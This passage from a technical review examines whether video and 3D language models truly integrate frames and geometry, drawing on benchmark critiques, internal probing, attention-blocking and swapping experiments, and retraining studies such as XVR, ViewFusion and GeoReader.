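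Gu and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 fell from 26.0% to 24.9% when the places appeared from new angles, and they take this as a sign that models lose track of space when the view changes. But both scores are at chance, so the drop doesn't show that the model lost an ability. Most models received only 128 frames per video, about one every 18 seconds on average, which may be too few to show how the camera moved or when an object first appeared.

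### Language models that receive a point cloud

Other models, called 3D language models, receive the geometry directly as a point cloud, which is a list of points on the surfaces of a room, each with three coordinates and usually a colour. The model turns these points into tokens, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the room from pictures. The two standard tests use scans from a collection called ScanNet. *ScanQA* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2021) contains more than 41,000 questions and answers about 800 rooms. SQA3D also describes where the person asking is standing and which way they are facing.

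In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained versions of two 3D large language models, LEO and Chat-Scene, on the questions and answers alone. The table shows the percentage of answers that match the expected one.

| Model and test | With the 3D scene | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| LEO, ScanQA | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| LEO, SQA3D | 52.2 | 50.6 |
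| Chat-Scene, SQA3D | 57.2 | 51.4 |

One of their examples is a question about the black rectangular object on the wall, which is nearly always a television. *LLaVA-3D* (2024) had already suggested that these tests may not measure 3D understanding.

Models that work from images alone also do well. *Spatial-MLLM* (2025) receives only video, yet it outperforms Chat-Scene and several other models with 3D input on both tests. Two models with 3D input score higher, one of them only on ScanQA. These systems use different language models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate what a point cloud adds.

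Ma and colleagues built a harder test, Real-3DQA, from the SQA3D questions. They removed every question that LEO, Chat-Scene or a third model answered correctly both with the scene and in its text-only version, and every question that GPT-4o-mini could guess. LEO's score dropped from 52.2 to 19.1 and Chat-Scene's from 57.2 to 22.1. Much of this drop occurred because the filtering removed questions that these models had answered correctly. The score of GPT4Scene, which was not used to filter the questions, also dropped, from 63.3 to 36.9.

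### The same question after turning round

Rewritten test items give clearer evidence about the models themselves. Ma and colleagues took situations such as an observer standing in front of a bin with a whiteboard on the right, and turned the observer by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The room and the question ("What is on my right?") stay the same, but the correct answer changes. A model that represents the layout correctly should be able to answer all four versions.

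They report how often a model gets at least one, two, three or all four versions right, and average these figures into a score. If $N$ is the number of correct answers out of four, that average is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} P(N \ge k) = \frac{E[N]}{4}$$

which is simply the model's accuracy over all the versions. For GPT4Scene, the best of the five models, it is 18.2%. The last column below shows the result if each answer had an independent 18.2% chance of being right.

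| Versions answered correctly | GPT4Scene | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| At least two | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| At least three | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| All four | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The two columns are almost the same, so a correct answer in one direction barely predicts whether GPT4Scene will be right after the observer turns. If the model knew the layout of some rooms and not of others, its correct answers would cluster, with more sets entirely right and more entirely wrong. *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (2025) similarly found that even when 3D language models correctly state how one object lies relative to another, they often fail when the question reverses the two.

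Ma and colleagues also changed the training, giving more weight to the words in an answer that a text-only model predicts poorly. Chat-Scene's score on Real-3DQA rose from 22.1 to 33.9, while its score on SQA3D fell from 57.2 to 48.9. The retrained version got 591 SQA3D questions wrong that the ordinary version had got right, and the text-only version answers 413 of those correctly. Choosing between the two versions by SQA3D score would therefore mean rejecting the one that appears to make more use of the scene. The gain on Real-3DQA is probably smaller than it looks, though, because the selection of questions removed many that the ordinary version answered correctly and did not lower the retrained version's score in the same way.

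## What measurements inside open models show

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for the cause of a wrong answer by reading the model's internal vectors at each stage or by cutting the connections between frames.

### Probes, blocked attention and swapped activations

A *linear probe* tests whether information is easy to read from a model's vectors at a given layer. For example, researchers might run many videos through the model, half of them backwards, and save the vectors. They then train a simple classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to tell forward from backward. If it succeeds on new videos, the vectors contain the video's direction in a simple form, though the model may not use it. A probe can also fail because the information is stored in a more complicated form.

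*Blocking attention*, also known as attention knockout, tests whether a connection matters. In symbols, the weighted sum that token $i$ receives in each layer is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in A(i)} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in A(i)} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the contribution of token $j$, $s_{ij}$ is how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match, and $A(i)$ is the set of tokens that $i$ can attend to. In most language models, $A(i)$ contains only token $i$ and the tokens before it, which is called *causal attention*. Researchers block a connection by removing tokens from $A(i)$, then measure how far the probability of the answer falls. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) distinguishes blocking connections between frames, within a frame, and from the video to the words.

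*Swapping activations*, or activation patching, means saving internal vectors from a model's run on an intact video and inserting them into its run on a shuffled one. If this restores the correct answer, the inserted vectors carried the information that the shuffled run lacked.

Blocking and swapping change the model's computation, so unlike probes, they can test what an answer depends on. But as with shuffled videos, some errors may occur only because the change puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

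### From frame to frame to question

In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) used questions from TempCompass to trace how information about time moves through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision, another open model. They gave each model eight frames, which Qwen2.5-VL merges into four. They blocked attention in five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

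In Qwen2.5-VL, which has 28 layers, preventing frames from attending to earlier frames lowered the answer's probability most around layer 10, by 4 to 6 percentage points. Preventing the question from attending to the frames had the largest effect around layer 15, lowering the probability by over 10 points on one type of task. The model generates its answer from the last token of the input. Preventing that token from attending to the frames had little effect at any layer, but preventing it from attending to the question lowered the probability by more than 40 points on some tasks. Information therefore seems to pass between frames first and then into the question tokens, from which the model produces its answer.

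Blocking the connections between frames has a small effect partly because information can bypass the blocked layers when there are only five of them. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) blocked these connections throughout the first half of the layers in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model they had trained further on video. They used TVBench questions that the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The last column shows how far accuracy would have fallen if the model had been guessing.

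| Task | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall if guessing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Action or its opposite | 24.1 | 50 |
| Which action came first | 20.2 | 50 |
| Order of two scenes | 18.0 | 50 |
| Direction of movement | 44.8 | 75 |
| Number of moving objects | 60.8 | 75 |

Blocking the early connections between frames hurt the model's performance on all five tasks, most of all on those about moving objects. On the others, it kept more than half of its above-chance performance, perhaps because it could still compare frames in later layers and through the question's tokens. Blocking the same connections mostly had no effect on the original image model, so training on video evidently taught the model to use them.

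Under causal attention, only the last frame's tokens can attend to every other frame. When Shi and colleagues let the question attend only to the first frame, the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 8 points. It usually fell by less than 2 when the question could attend only to the last frame. They conclude that the last frame gathers information from the whole sequence.

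The last frame might instead be more informative by itself, for example because it shows the final colour of an object. To rule this out, the researchers reversed the videos. The first frame shown, originally the last, now helped most, and the last did most harm. If they were still measuring the probability of the original answer, this could be because the last frame shown contained information from the whole reversed sequence. But a still picture of the final colour would also favour the original answer wherever it appeared, so the control doesn't separate the two explanations.

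Another of their experiments is better evidence. They let the question attend only to the last frame in layers 10 to 20. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 66.5% to 64.1%, although the question could still attend to the other frames in earlier and later layers.

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the same two model families with pairs of Italian sentences, one of which described the video correctly. They blocked one part of the prompt at a time and found that information from the video enters mainly through the answer options. Nouns matter most there, while verbs matter more when the sentences differ in the order of events.

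Qwen2.5-VL chose the correct letter for 77% of the pairs about time, but it gave the correct sentence the higher probability for only 43%, which is below chance. The models may assign higher probabilities to some time expressions than to others, whatever the video shows. Since the internal measurements use sentence probabilities, they may partly reflect this bias.

### Frames backwards, position codes forwards

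In most models, a frame's place in the video can affect the computation through its position codes (the numbers used by rotary embedding) and through causal attention. Shi and colleagues tested these two routes separately in Qwen2.5-VL. Reversing the time codes while keeping the frames in order lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1 to 2 points. Reversing the frames while keeping the codes in order lowered it by 8 to 15 points. They conclude that models get temporal order from causal attention and hardly at all from position codes.

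Rahman applied a similar conflict to newer models but scored the answers differently. Take a clip in which a background changes from pink to blue:

1. Reverse the frames, so that the blue ones arrive first.
2. Let every frame keep its original position code. The first blue frame to arrive then carries the highest number.
3. Ask what happens in the clip. "Blue to pink" matches the order in which the frames arrive, and "pink to blue" matches the codes.
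4. Run the same reversed frames again with codes that match their new order, to check that the model can follow the clip when nothing conflicts.

The table gives results for two TVBench tasks. Guessing would score 25% on direction of movement and 50% on scene order.

| Model and task | No conflict: reversed event | Conflict: reversed event | Conflict: original event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, direction | 79% | 65% | 5% |
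| Molmo2 8B, direction | 60% | 8% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, scene order | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Molmo2 8B, scene order | 78% | 15% | 85% |

Qwen3-VL mostly describes the reversed event, which is the one it was shown. Molmo2 does too when the codes match the frames, but changing only the codes makes it describe the original event. The two models have almost equal multi-frame gains on TempCompass, so that measure doesn't distinguish them.

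The evidence is stronger for Molmo2 than for Qwen3-VL. On TempCompass questions about attribute changes, counting only those the model could not answer from one frame, Qwen3-VL 8B favoured the reversed answer by 24 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 45). The 4B version was evenly split. The written timestamps also still increased in the order the frames arrived, so Qwen3-VL may have taken part of the order from the text. Reversing only the timestamps lowered the 4B version's accuracy on attribute changes from 78% to 64%.

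### Why causal attention does not explain Molmo2

Molmo2's visual tokens can attend to all other visual tokens, including later ones, so $A(i)$ in the formula above contains the same visual tokens whatever order they arrive in. The match $s_{ij}$ depends on the tokens' contents and position codes, and a sum doesn't change when its terms are reordered. If every frame keeps its code, a reversed clip is therefore almost the same input to Molmo2 as the original, apart from the timestamps. Molmo2 takes the order from the codes largely because its design records order mainly there, rather than because it favors the codes over the pixels.

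Under causal attention, the order of the frames changes $A(i)$. The blue frames can attend to the pink ones in the original clip, and reversing the clip lets the pink frames attend to the blue ones instead. This preserves some information about the order even when the codes stay the same.

Rahman's shuffling experiments on TempCompass fit this explanation:

| Input | Molmo2 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|
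| Intact | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Frames shuffled, codes in order of arrival | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Frames shuffled, each keeping its own code | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Frames in order, codes shuffled | 55.3% | 67.1% |

In Molmo2, scrambling the codes does as much harm as scrambling the frames, and restoring the codes reverses nearly all of that harm. The codes account for much less of the harm in Qwen3-VL.

Causal attention doesn't guarantee that a model follows the order of arrival, either. PerceptionLM uses causal attention, like Qwen3-VL, but numbers its tokens with a single running count, like Molmo2. Under the conflict, its answers matched the original attribute change about 71% of the time and the reversed one about 20%. The account in *Causality Matters* therefore describes how Qwen2.5-VL and similar models represent time, not how VLMs do in general. Rahman does not attribute the differences to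 any one design choice, because the models also differ in their training.

Two models with equal scores can therefore be vulnerable to opposite faults. Judging by the table, if a program selected the frames most relevant to a question and gave them to the model in order of relevance, each with its original code, Molmo2 would lose about a point and Qwen3-VL about ten. If a software error scrambled the codes but not the frames, Molmo2 would lose over 17 points and Qwen3-VL about four. Frames and codes agree in normal use, so Rahman does not present the conflict test as an estimate of everyday error rates.

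Rahman also trained a linear probe to read each frame's place in the sequence from the vectors of Qwen3-VL 4B. Its accuracy rose from 27% at layer 3 to 84% at layer 20, compared with about 10% for guessing. Reversing the position codes reduced the probe's accuracy at layer 20 to 18%, but reduced the model's accuracy on TempCompass only from 70.3% to 65.5%. Either the model relies mainly on some other record of the order, or reversing the codes changed the format the probe had learned to read. In both cases, the probe's failure doesn't mean that the model has lost the ability to track frame order.

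### Encoding failure and prior override

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* uses probes to separate two causes of error. In an *encoding failure*, the model never represents the visual signal. In a *prior override*, it represents the signal, but expectation or wording outweighs it. For example, if a model is shown a reversed film of a burning candle and reports that the candle melts, it may have failed to represent the candle growing, or it may have represented this and still given the usual description. Changes to the later layers could correct only the override, because they can't recover a signal the model never represented.

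Sethuraman and colleagues trained two sets of probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained one set to distinguish forward from reversed videos, using 1,300 pairs of clips, and the other to identify camera movements (zooming in or out, or panning left or right), using 1,600 synthetic clips.

| Stage | Time direction (chance 50%) | Camera motion (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
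| Projector | 71.3% | 37.8% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 36.1% |
| Layer 9 | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Layer 18 | 51.4% | 32.8% |
| Layer 26 | 53.0% | 34.2% |

They classify camera motion as an encoding failure because the probe does poorly at every stage. They classify time direction as an override because a readable signal fades inside the language model.

Any camera-motion signal is weak at best, but "never encoded" is too strong. On 320 test clips, 39% is well above chance. The encoder probe was also trained on vectors averaged over the whole picture, which removes most information about where things are. In the synthetic pans, whatever leaves the picture on one side re-enters on the other, so this average would hardly change even if the encoder had recorded every position. However, the probes on the language model read a single token without averaging and did no better, and the model's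 own answers about camera movement were at chance.

The image encoder can compare frames only by merging neighbouring ones in pairs. It processes the pairs separately by design, so when Sethuraman and colleagues gave it four frames, attention between the two pairs was exactly 0.0% in all 32 layers.

A probe scored 73% at reading the direction of time from the encoder, but it received the vectors for all the pairs side by side, in order, so it could have compared them itself. The score shows that the encoder passes on the evidence needed to work out the direction, but not that it represents the direction.

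Sethuraman and colleagues attribute the failures on masked and quartered pictures to the missing connections. To test this, they split a diagram of points joined by lines across four frames. The model correctly reported connections within one pair of frames but always missed the line that crossed from one pair to the other, even when it was ten pixels wide. It counted objects correctly with the same split. The language model can apparently combine whole objects from different frames but can't join two halves of a line once the encoder has processed them separately. The evidence is thin because they repeated each test five times with randomness turned off, so the repeats all gave the same result and added no information.

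### False claims and blank videos

If the override explanation is right, a confident statement from the user should be able to outweigh the video. To test this, Sethuraman and colleagues paired 186 videos with 2,232 false claims, such as that someone poured milk out of a bowl when the video showed them pouring it in. They presented each claim in the prompt as the observation of someone who had carefully studied the video, and asked the model to agree or disagree.

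| | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| People | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.9% |

Of the eleven models tested, all except Gemini rejected fewer than half of the claims. Every claim was false, so a model would score 100% by always disagreeing and 0% by always agreeing. Without matching true claims, the test can't separate deference to the user from a general habit of agreeing. A model may also have agreed because it had not noticed the detail in question, which would be an encoding failure.

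To look for the cause, the researchers measured how much of the final token's attention goes to the video. In Qwen models trained to follow instructions, an assertive false claim lowered this share by about 5 percentage points on average and by about 15 in the last layer. In a version without that training, the average drop was about 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Shi and colleagues' blocking experiment is another reason for caution, because completely blocking the final token's attention to the frames hardly changed Qwen2.5-VL's answers to TempCompass questions.

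In the blank-video test, Sethuraman and colleagues showed ten seconds of black and asked for the first or last action in the cooking video. One option was that the answer could not be determined. People always chose it, while GPT-5-nano chose it 56.8% of the time, the three Qwen2.5-VL models about 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.3%. The question implies that there is an action to report, which encourages a guess.

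When the researchers rearranged the steps of real cooking videos, however, Gemini gave the answer that matched the new order 69.1% of the time. The Qwen2.5-VL models did so 14% to 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Across the blank, rearranged and unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of each model's errors were the answer that fits the usual recipe, compared with about a third if the errors were random.

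The most striking result concerns Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. Sethuraman and colleagues compared its probabilities for the first token of the answer when it received a real video, a blank one, or random noise. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

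| Prompt | Real video versus blank | Real video versus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.27 | 1.98 |
| Assertive | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Under the assertive prompt, replacing the real video with noise barely changed the model's first token. This is stronger evidence than the attention measurements because it comes from changing the video while keeping the prompt fixed.

The two prompts also differ in format. The neutral one is an open question, such as what is happening in the video, and an answer can begin in many ways. The example of the assertive prompt asks for the last action and lists four cooking steps, which narrows the possible first tokens regardless of the video. Part of the fall from 1.98 to 0.10 may therefore come from the format. However, Sethuraman and colleagues also report that the full answers to the real and blank videos were the same under the assertive prompt, which the format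 alone would not explain. They describe only one real video in this experiment, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Whether the direction of time is lost or moved

The blocking experiments and the encoder measurements are compatible. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder processes each pair of frames separately, and its language model then connects the pairs in its early and middle layers. Missing connections in the encoder therefore can't by themselves explain why a model fails to combine frames, though they may explain why it can't join fragments of a picture.

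The drop in the probe's accuracy on time direction between layers 9 and 18 is harder to interpret. Sethuraman and colleagues take this as the point where expectations replace the evidence, but Shi and colleagues found that information moves from the frames to the question at around layer 15 of the same model. When they deleted all the frame tokens from layer 20 onwards, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% before, so the model no longer needed those tokens by then.

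Within the language model, Sethuraman and colleagues probed only the last visual token, so they would have missed information about the direction if it had moved into the question's tokens. Their prompt also called for a general description of the video, which did not specifically require the model to retain the direction.

Rahman found that models shown reversed clips are biased toward the usual order of events. This shows that expectation influences the answer, but not whether the model first represented the true direction. Neither study ran the decisive experiment, which would ask about the direction and probe the question's tokens in the late layers. If the probe could read the correct direction while the model gave the wrong answer, the model would have represented the true direction and then overridden it.

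The layer at which the transfer happens also varies between models. Rahman ran models on shuffled videos and inserted vectors from the intact videos into the second half of the layers only. This restored almost nothing in PerceptionLM 3B, which scored 53.1%, compared with 52.7% on shuffled videos and 67.4% on intact ones. In Qwen3-VL 8B, it recovered about three quarters of the loss. Evidently, most of the information from the frames had already reached the words by the halfway point in PerceptionLM, but was still reaching them after that point in Qwen3-VL. A probe at a fixed depth can therefore give different results in two models that use the same information.

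All the models measured internally are open and have at most about 10 billion parameters. Only the developers of Gemini and GPT models could repeat these experiments on them, because outsiders can't probe the models, block their attention or change their position codes. Gemini 2.5 Pro often makes the same kinds of error as Qwen2.5-VL on masked frames and blank videos, but the cause may be different. It rejected 79% of the false claims, compared with 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so testing the smaller model doesn't reliably show how easily a user's words can outweigh the video in a larger model.

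## Whether training and added geometry make models integrate

Retraining can test explanations that internal measurements leave open. If a model learns a skill from extra training, with no change to its design, then the design was not the barrier. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind, as with the 400 moving-dot videos from SpookyBench. A success can also mislead, because a model may learn a benchmark's usual answers, as LLaVA-Video did on VSI-Bench, or improve mainly on the kind of test it trained for, as ORGANIC-3D did with erased organs. Gains are therefore the strongest evidence that a model has learned the skill when they carry over to new scenes and new kinds of question.

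Retraining part of a model can help locate a fault. In a small experiment, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) fine-tuned the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches, using ordinary questions about their content and none about rotation. The model then recognised 81.5% of rotated sketches, up from 12.7%. The image encoder had not changed, so it must already have been supplying the information the language model needed.

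### Questions about how photographs relate

Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-View Spatial Reasoning from Cross-View Relations*, applied retraining to cross-view correspondence. Their training set, XVR, has 103,576 questions, each with three to six images from object photographs or robot cameras. The questions follow the steps by which standard software reconstructs a scene from photographs:

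- To match points across views, the model sees the same physical point marked in several images and picks the coloured dot that marks it in another. A variant uses arrows instead of dots.
- To check consistency, it finds the one image in which the dot is in the wrong place. A variant asks which image shows a different moment from the others.
- To locate a viewpoint, it picks the image that a camera at a marked position would have taken. Variants ask, for example, which image comes from the left-hand camera.

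Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on XVR and tested it on 1,866 questions about a category of object and a robot that the training had left out. Five of the eight tasks were:

| Task | Guessing | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point | 20.0% | 46.6% | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Match a direction | 25.0% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 67.1% |
| Find the misplaced dot | 22.2% | 23.1% | 84.9% | 88.5% |
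| Find the camera's image | 33.3% | 19.5% | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Find the image from another moment | 33.3% | 45.3% | 41.2% | 77.1% |

Training raised the model's score over all eight tasks from 36.8% to 68.1%, compared with 83.9% for people. The model went from guessing to nearly human accuracy at finding the misplaced dot, so its design does not prevent it from comparing points across views. But some of the improvement probably comes from learning the question format. Before training, the model scored well below chance at finding the camera's image, which suggests that it often misunderstood the question or gave an unusable answer.

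The task about time is the exception, with seven fewer correct answers after training. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the training favoured geometry over sensitivity to time, since most of its questions compare images from the same moment. A drop this small may be chance, but XVR includes training examples of this task, and they evidently did not help.

The test used new scenes but the same kinds of question as the training. On the small version of MindCube, which asks different kinds of question, the gains were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 39.5% on locating objects among several views, but by only half a point on each of the other two types of question, where it stayed near the one-third expected from guessing. Jeong and colleagues point out that these two types involve a moving camera, which XVR lacks. The largest gain on an outside test was 7.6 points, on questions about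 whether an object would fit into a gap. Each of those questions shows a single photograph, and the gain amounts to eight more correct answers.

Increasing the data to 500,000 questions raised the score on XVR's own test further, to 73.8%, but Jeong and colleagues did not repeat the outside tests with that much data. On the evidence so far, a small model can learn to match marked points almost perfectly without getting much better at working out the layout of a room.

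### Aligning the views before answering

Training can also change the order in which a model works. In *ViewFusion*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to begin every answer by describing how the camera moved between the photographs and where the objects stand relative to one another. The model reasons about the question and chooses an option only after this description.

It first learned this format from 18,000 worked examples, then practised on 16,000 questions with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The score was

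$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{length}}$$

The first term rewards the correct option, and the second rewards having the required parts in the right order. The third is a small bonus for correct answers of moderate length. The score does not depend on whether the account of the camera's movement is true.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-4B | ViewFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
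| MindCube | 33.0% | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| MMSI-Bench | 25.0% | 30.1% | 35.4% |
| ViewSpatial | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.4% |

ViewFusion gained 40 points on MindCube, but its training data included MindCube's training questions. It gained 5.3 and 2.9 points on the other two benchmarks, which were not part of its training data.

Ablations on MMSI-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions that each involve several images, suggest that the alignment step accounts for less than half of the 5.3 points. A version trained with reinforcement learning but left to reason freely scored 33.4%, so requiring the alignment step added 2.0 points, or about 20 questions, which could be chance. Without reinforcement learning, the model scored 32.4%.

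The results by question type are better evidence for alignment. On questions about how two camera positions relate, the original model scored 30.1%, free reasoning 37.6% and ViewFusion 46.2%. On camera motion, the scores were 21.6%, 31.1% and 40.5%. The alignment step writes out both kinds of information. But ViewFusion did worse than the original model on measurements (35.9% against 45.3%) and on questions that need several steps (23.2% against 26.7%), while free reasoning did slightly better than the original on both. Each type has few questions, so the exact differences are uncertain. A more direct test would replace the written alignment with a false one and check whether the answer changes to match.

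Longer reasoning alone did not help. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-4B, trained to write long chains of reasoning, scored 29.0% on MMSI-Bench, slightly below the ordinary version. Thinking versions also mostly did worse at counting on OneScene-Bench.

### Half a million training videos

In a much larger training experiment, *Video-MME-Logical*, Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate video clips for 25 tasks, such as following a ball under shuffled cups, reading a word that appears one letter at a time, and counting symbols. People scored 95.9% on the test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28.6%, GPT-5.4 22.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B 11.9%. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower, at 6.6%, but Kimi-VL improved from 2.9% to 7.6% with thinking.

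Kwan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on up to 500,000 generated examples. Its score reached 36.8% with the first 25,000 examples, peaked at 39.2% with 375,000, and was 37.7% with all 500,000. The peak was a gain of 27.3 points but was still 56.7 points below the human score.

The training examples included written reasoning that listed what happened in each clip, such as which cups changed places and when. This reasoning helped, since models trained only on the final answers reached 30.6% at best. Writing out steps therefore seems to help a model that has learned to record the relevant events, even though generic thinking mostly did not help.

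All the training clips were easy ones, so the harder test clips show whether the model learned a general method. The hard cup clips, for example, have eight swaps in 20 seconds instead of four in 10, so the pace is the same and only the sequence is longer.

| Skill | Original, hard | 25,000 examples, hard | 375,000 examples, hard | 375,000 examples, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and speed | 12.5% | 53.0% | 69.5% | 82.5% |
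| Order of events | 19.5% | 34.5% | 37.0% | 60.5% |
| Combining partial views | 11.0% | 27.5% | 26.5% | 49.0% |
| Counting over time | 0.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 41.6% |
| Tracking hidden objects | 4.8% | 6.5% | 4.2% | 40.2% |

Most of the gain carried over for movement and speed, but none did for tracking hidden objects. Some decline is expected because errors accumulate. If a model follows four swaps correctly 40% of the time and each swap is equally likely to cause an error, it should follow eight about 16% of the time ($0.40^2$). The measured 4% is well below that, though the category mixes several tasks and the estimate is rough. For counting, the additional easy examples undid an earlier improvement on hard clips. The model may have learned habits that suit short clips, such as answering with small numbers.

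The remaining gap doesn't prove that the architecture is at fault. Kwan and colleagues trained only the language model, keeping the image encoder and projector fixed, and they tested this training on one model of moderate size, using only easy clips. Some of the improvement from the first 25,000 examples may also be in how the model presents its answers rather than in how well it tracks. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly, and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 0.0%, less than it would have scored by guessing on the multiple-choice tasks.

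### Features from a 3D reconstruction network

Instead of training a VLM to work out how views relate, developers can give it the output of a network that already does so. The usual choice is VGGT, which estimates camera positions, depth and 3D points from ordinary photographs and compares all the images with one another in the process. For each image, as *SpatialStack* (2026) explains, it produces patch tokens for local geometry, a camera token for the viewpoint, and several "register" tokens for the scene as a whole. The simplest way to use the patch tokens is to add them to the VLM's own visual tokens:

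$$F = F_V + \mathrm{MLP}(F_G)$$

$F_V$ are the visual tokens, $F_G$ are the geometry tokens, and the MLP is a small network that converts one format into the other. *Learning from Videos for 3D World* (2025) introduced an early model of this kind and found these internal features more useful than the depth maps and 3D points that VGGT computes from them.

Models with added geometry are usually also trained on many spatial questions, so a fair comparison needs a model with the same training but no added geometry. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with two 4-billion-parameter models in *Render to Reason*. Adding geometry features from VGGT raised the models' scores by 0.1 and 1.0 points on VSI-Bench and by 0.9 and 0.8 points on ReVSI. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, that added geometry helped little in static scenes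 and sometimes hurt performance on videos with moving objects.

Both groups blame the training questions. A model can answer many of them from the pictures and general knowledge, so training does little to make it use the geometry. Zhang and colleagues therefore hide some of the visual tokens during training, so that the model has to get the missing information from the geometry tokens.

Wu and colleagues added a training task that requires both the geometry and the visual tokens. Given five frames and the position of another camera, the model has to predict what that camera would see, as a coarse grid of labels such as floor, wall and table. Its prediction resembled the last frame it received when it lacked the geometry, and included the wrong kinds of objects when it lacked the visual tokens. In one of the two models, training on this task increased the benefit of VGGT's features from 0.1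 to 3.0 points on VSI-Bench and from 0.9 to 2.1 on ReVSI. Their full system scores 75.3 on VSI-Bench but only 54.5 on ReVSI, so much of its skill may still be specific to the kind of question in VSI-Bench.

### Removing or swapping the geometry

A higher score with geometry doesn't show how the model uses it. In *GT-VLM*, Xun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how their model uses geometry by changing the geometry tokens while keeping the pictures and questions the same. The model combines Qwen3.5-4B with a newer version of VGGT.

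| Geometry supplied | VSI-Bench score |
|---|---|
| From the correct scene | 67.4 |
| Patch tokens from another scene | 66.6 |
| Camera and register tokens from another scene | 63.3 |
| All tokens from another scene | 63.5 |
| All tokens set to zero | 58.5 |
| None, in a model with the same training questions | 63.3 |

With geometry from the wrong scene, the model scores about the same as one that never had any, so its whole advantage seems to come from geometry that fits the scene. Setting the geometry tokens to zero lowers the score more than twice as much. That overstates how much the model depends on geometry, because the score falls almost five points below that of the model without geometry. Much of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar input.

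The patch tokens seem to contribute, even though the full model loses little when only its patch tokens come from another scene. A version trained with only the patch tokens scored 66.9, close to the full model's 67.4. Setting the patch tokens to zero also lowered the full model's score more (6.3 points) than setting the camera and register tokens to zero (4.1). The two kinds of token probably carry much of the same information, which would explain why swapping only the patch tokens has little effect.

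Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, ran a similar test on MindCube. Their system uses a converter to turn each camera position into a token. They first trained the converter so that an unchanged VLM could describe the camera's movement from these tokens, for example as 0.4 metres to the right with a turn of 23 degrees. For comparison, they tested an early-stage version of 3DThinker, whose developers trained its internal vectors to resemble VGGT's features.

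| Geometry | GeoReader | 3DThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.2% | 62.7% |
| Set to zero | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| Mismatched | 63.1% | 61.5% |

3DThinker's answers hardly depend on the vectors that its training shaped, so a model can represent geometry without using it. GeoReader, however, does use geometry. When the camera positions were assigned to the wrong photographs, it scored lower than the same VLM trained without geometry (68.6%), as one would expect if it relied on those positions.

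How the geometry enters the model also matters. When Li and colleagues skipped the step that teaches the converter to produce readable tokens, accuracy was 54.7%, lower than with no geometry. *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that giving the model explicit measurements of a scene without the frames improved its numerical estimates but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Giving it both the measurements and the frames worked best.

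Li and colleagues supplied the true camera positions in the experiment that scored 89.2%, so that figure doesn't measure what the VLM can work out from photographs alone. With positions and depth estimated from the images, the system scored 81.1%. It had also trained on MindCube's own questions. On six other benchmarks, adding geometry raised scores by 2.9 points on questions about sizes, distances and camera motion, and by 0.3 points on the other questions.

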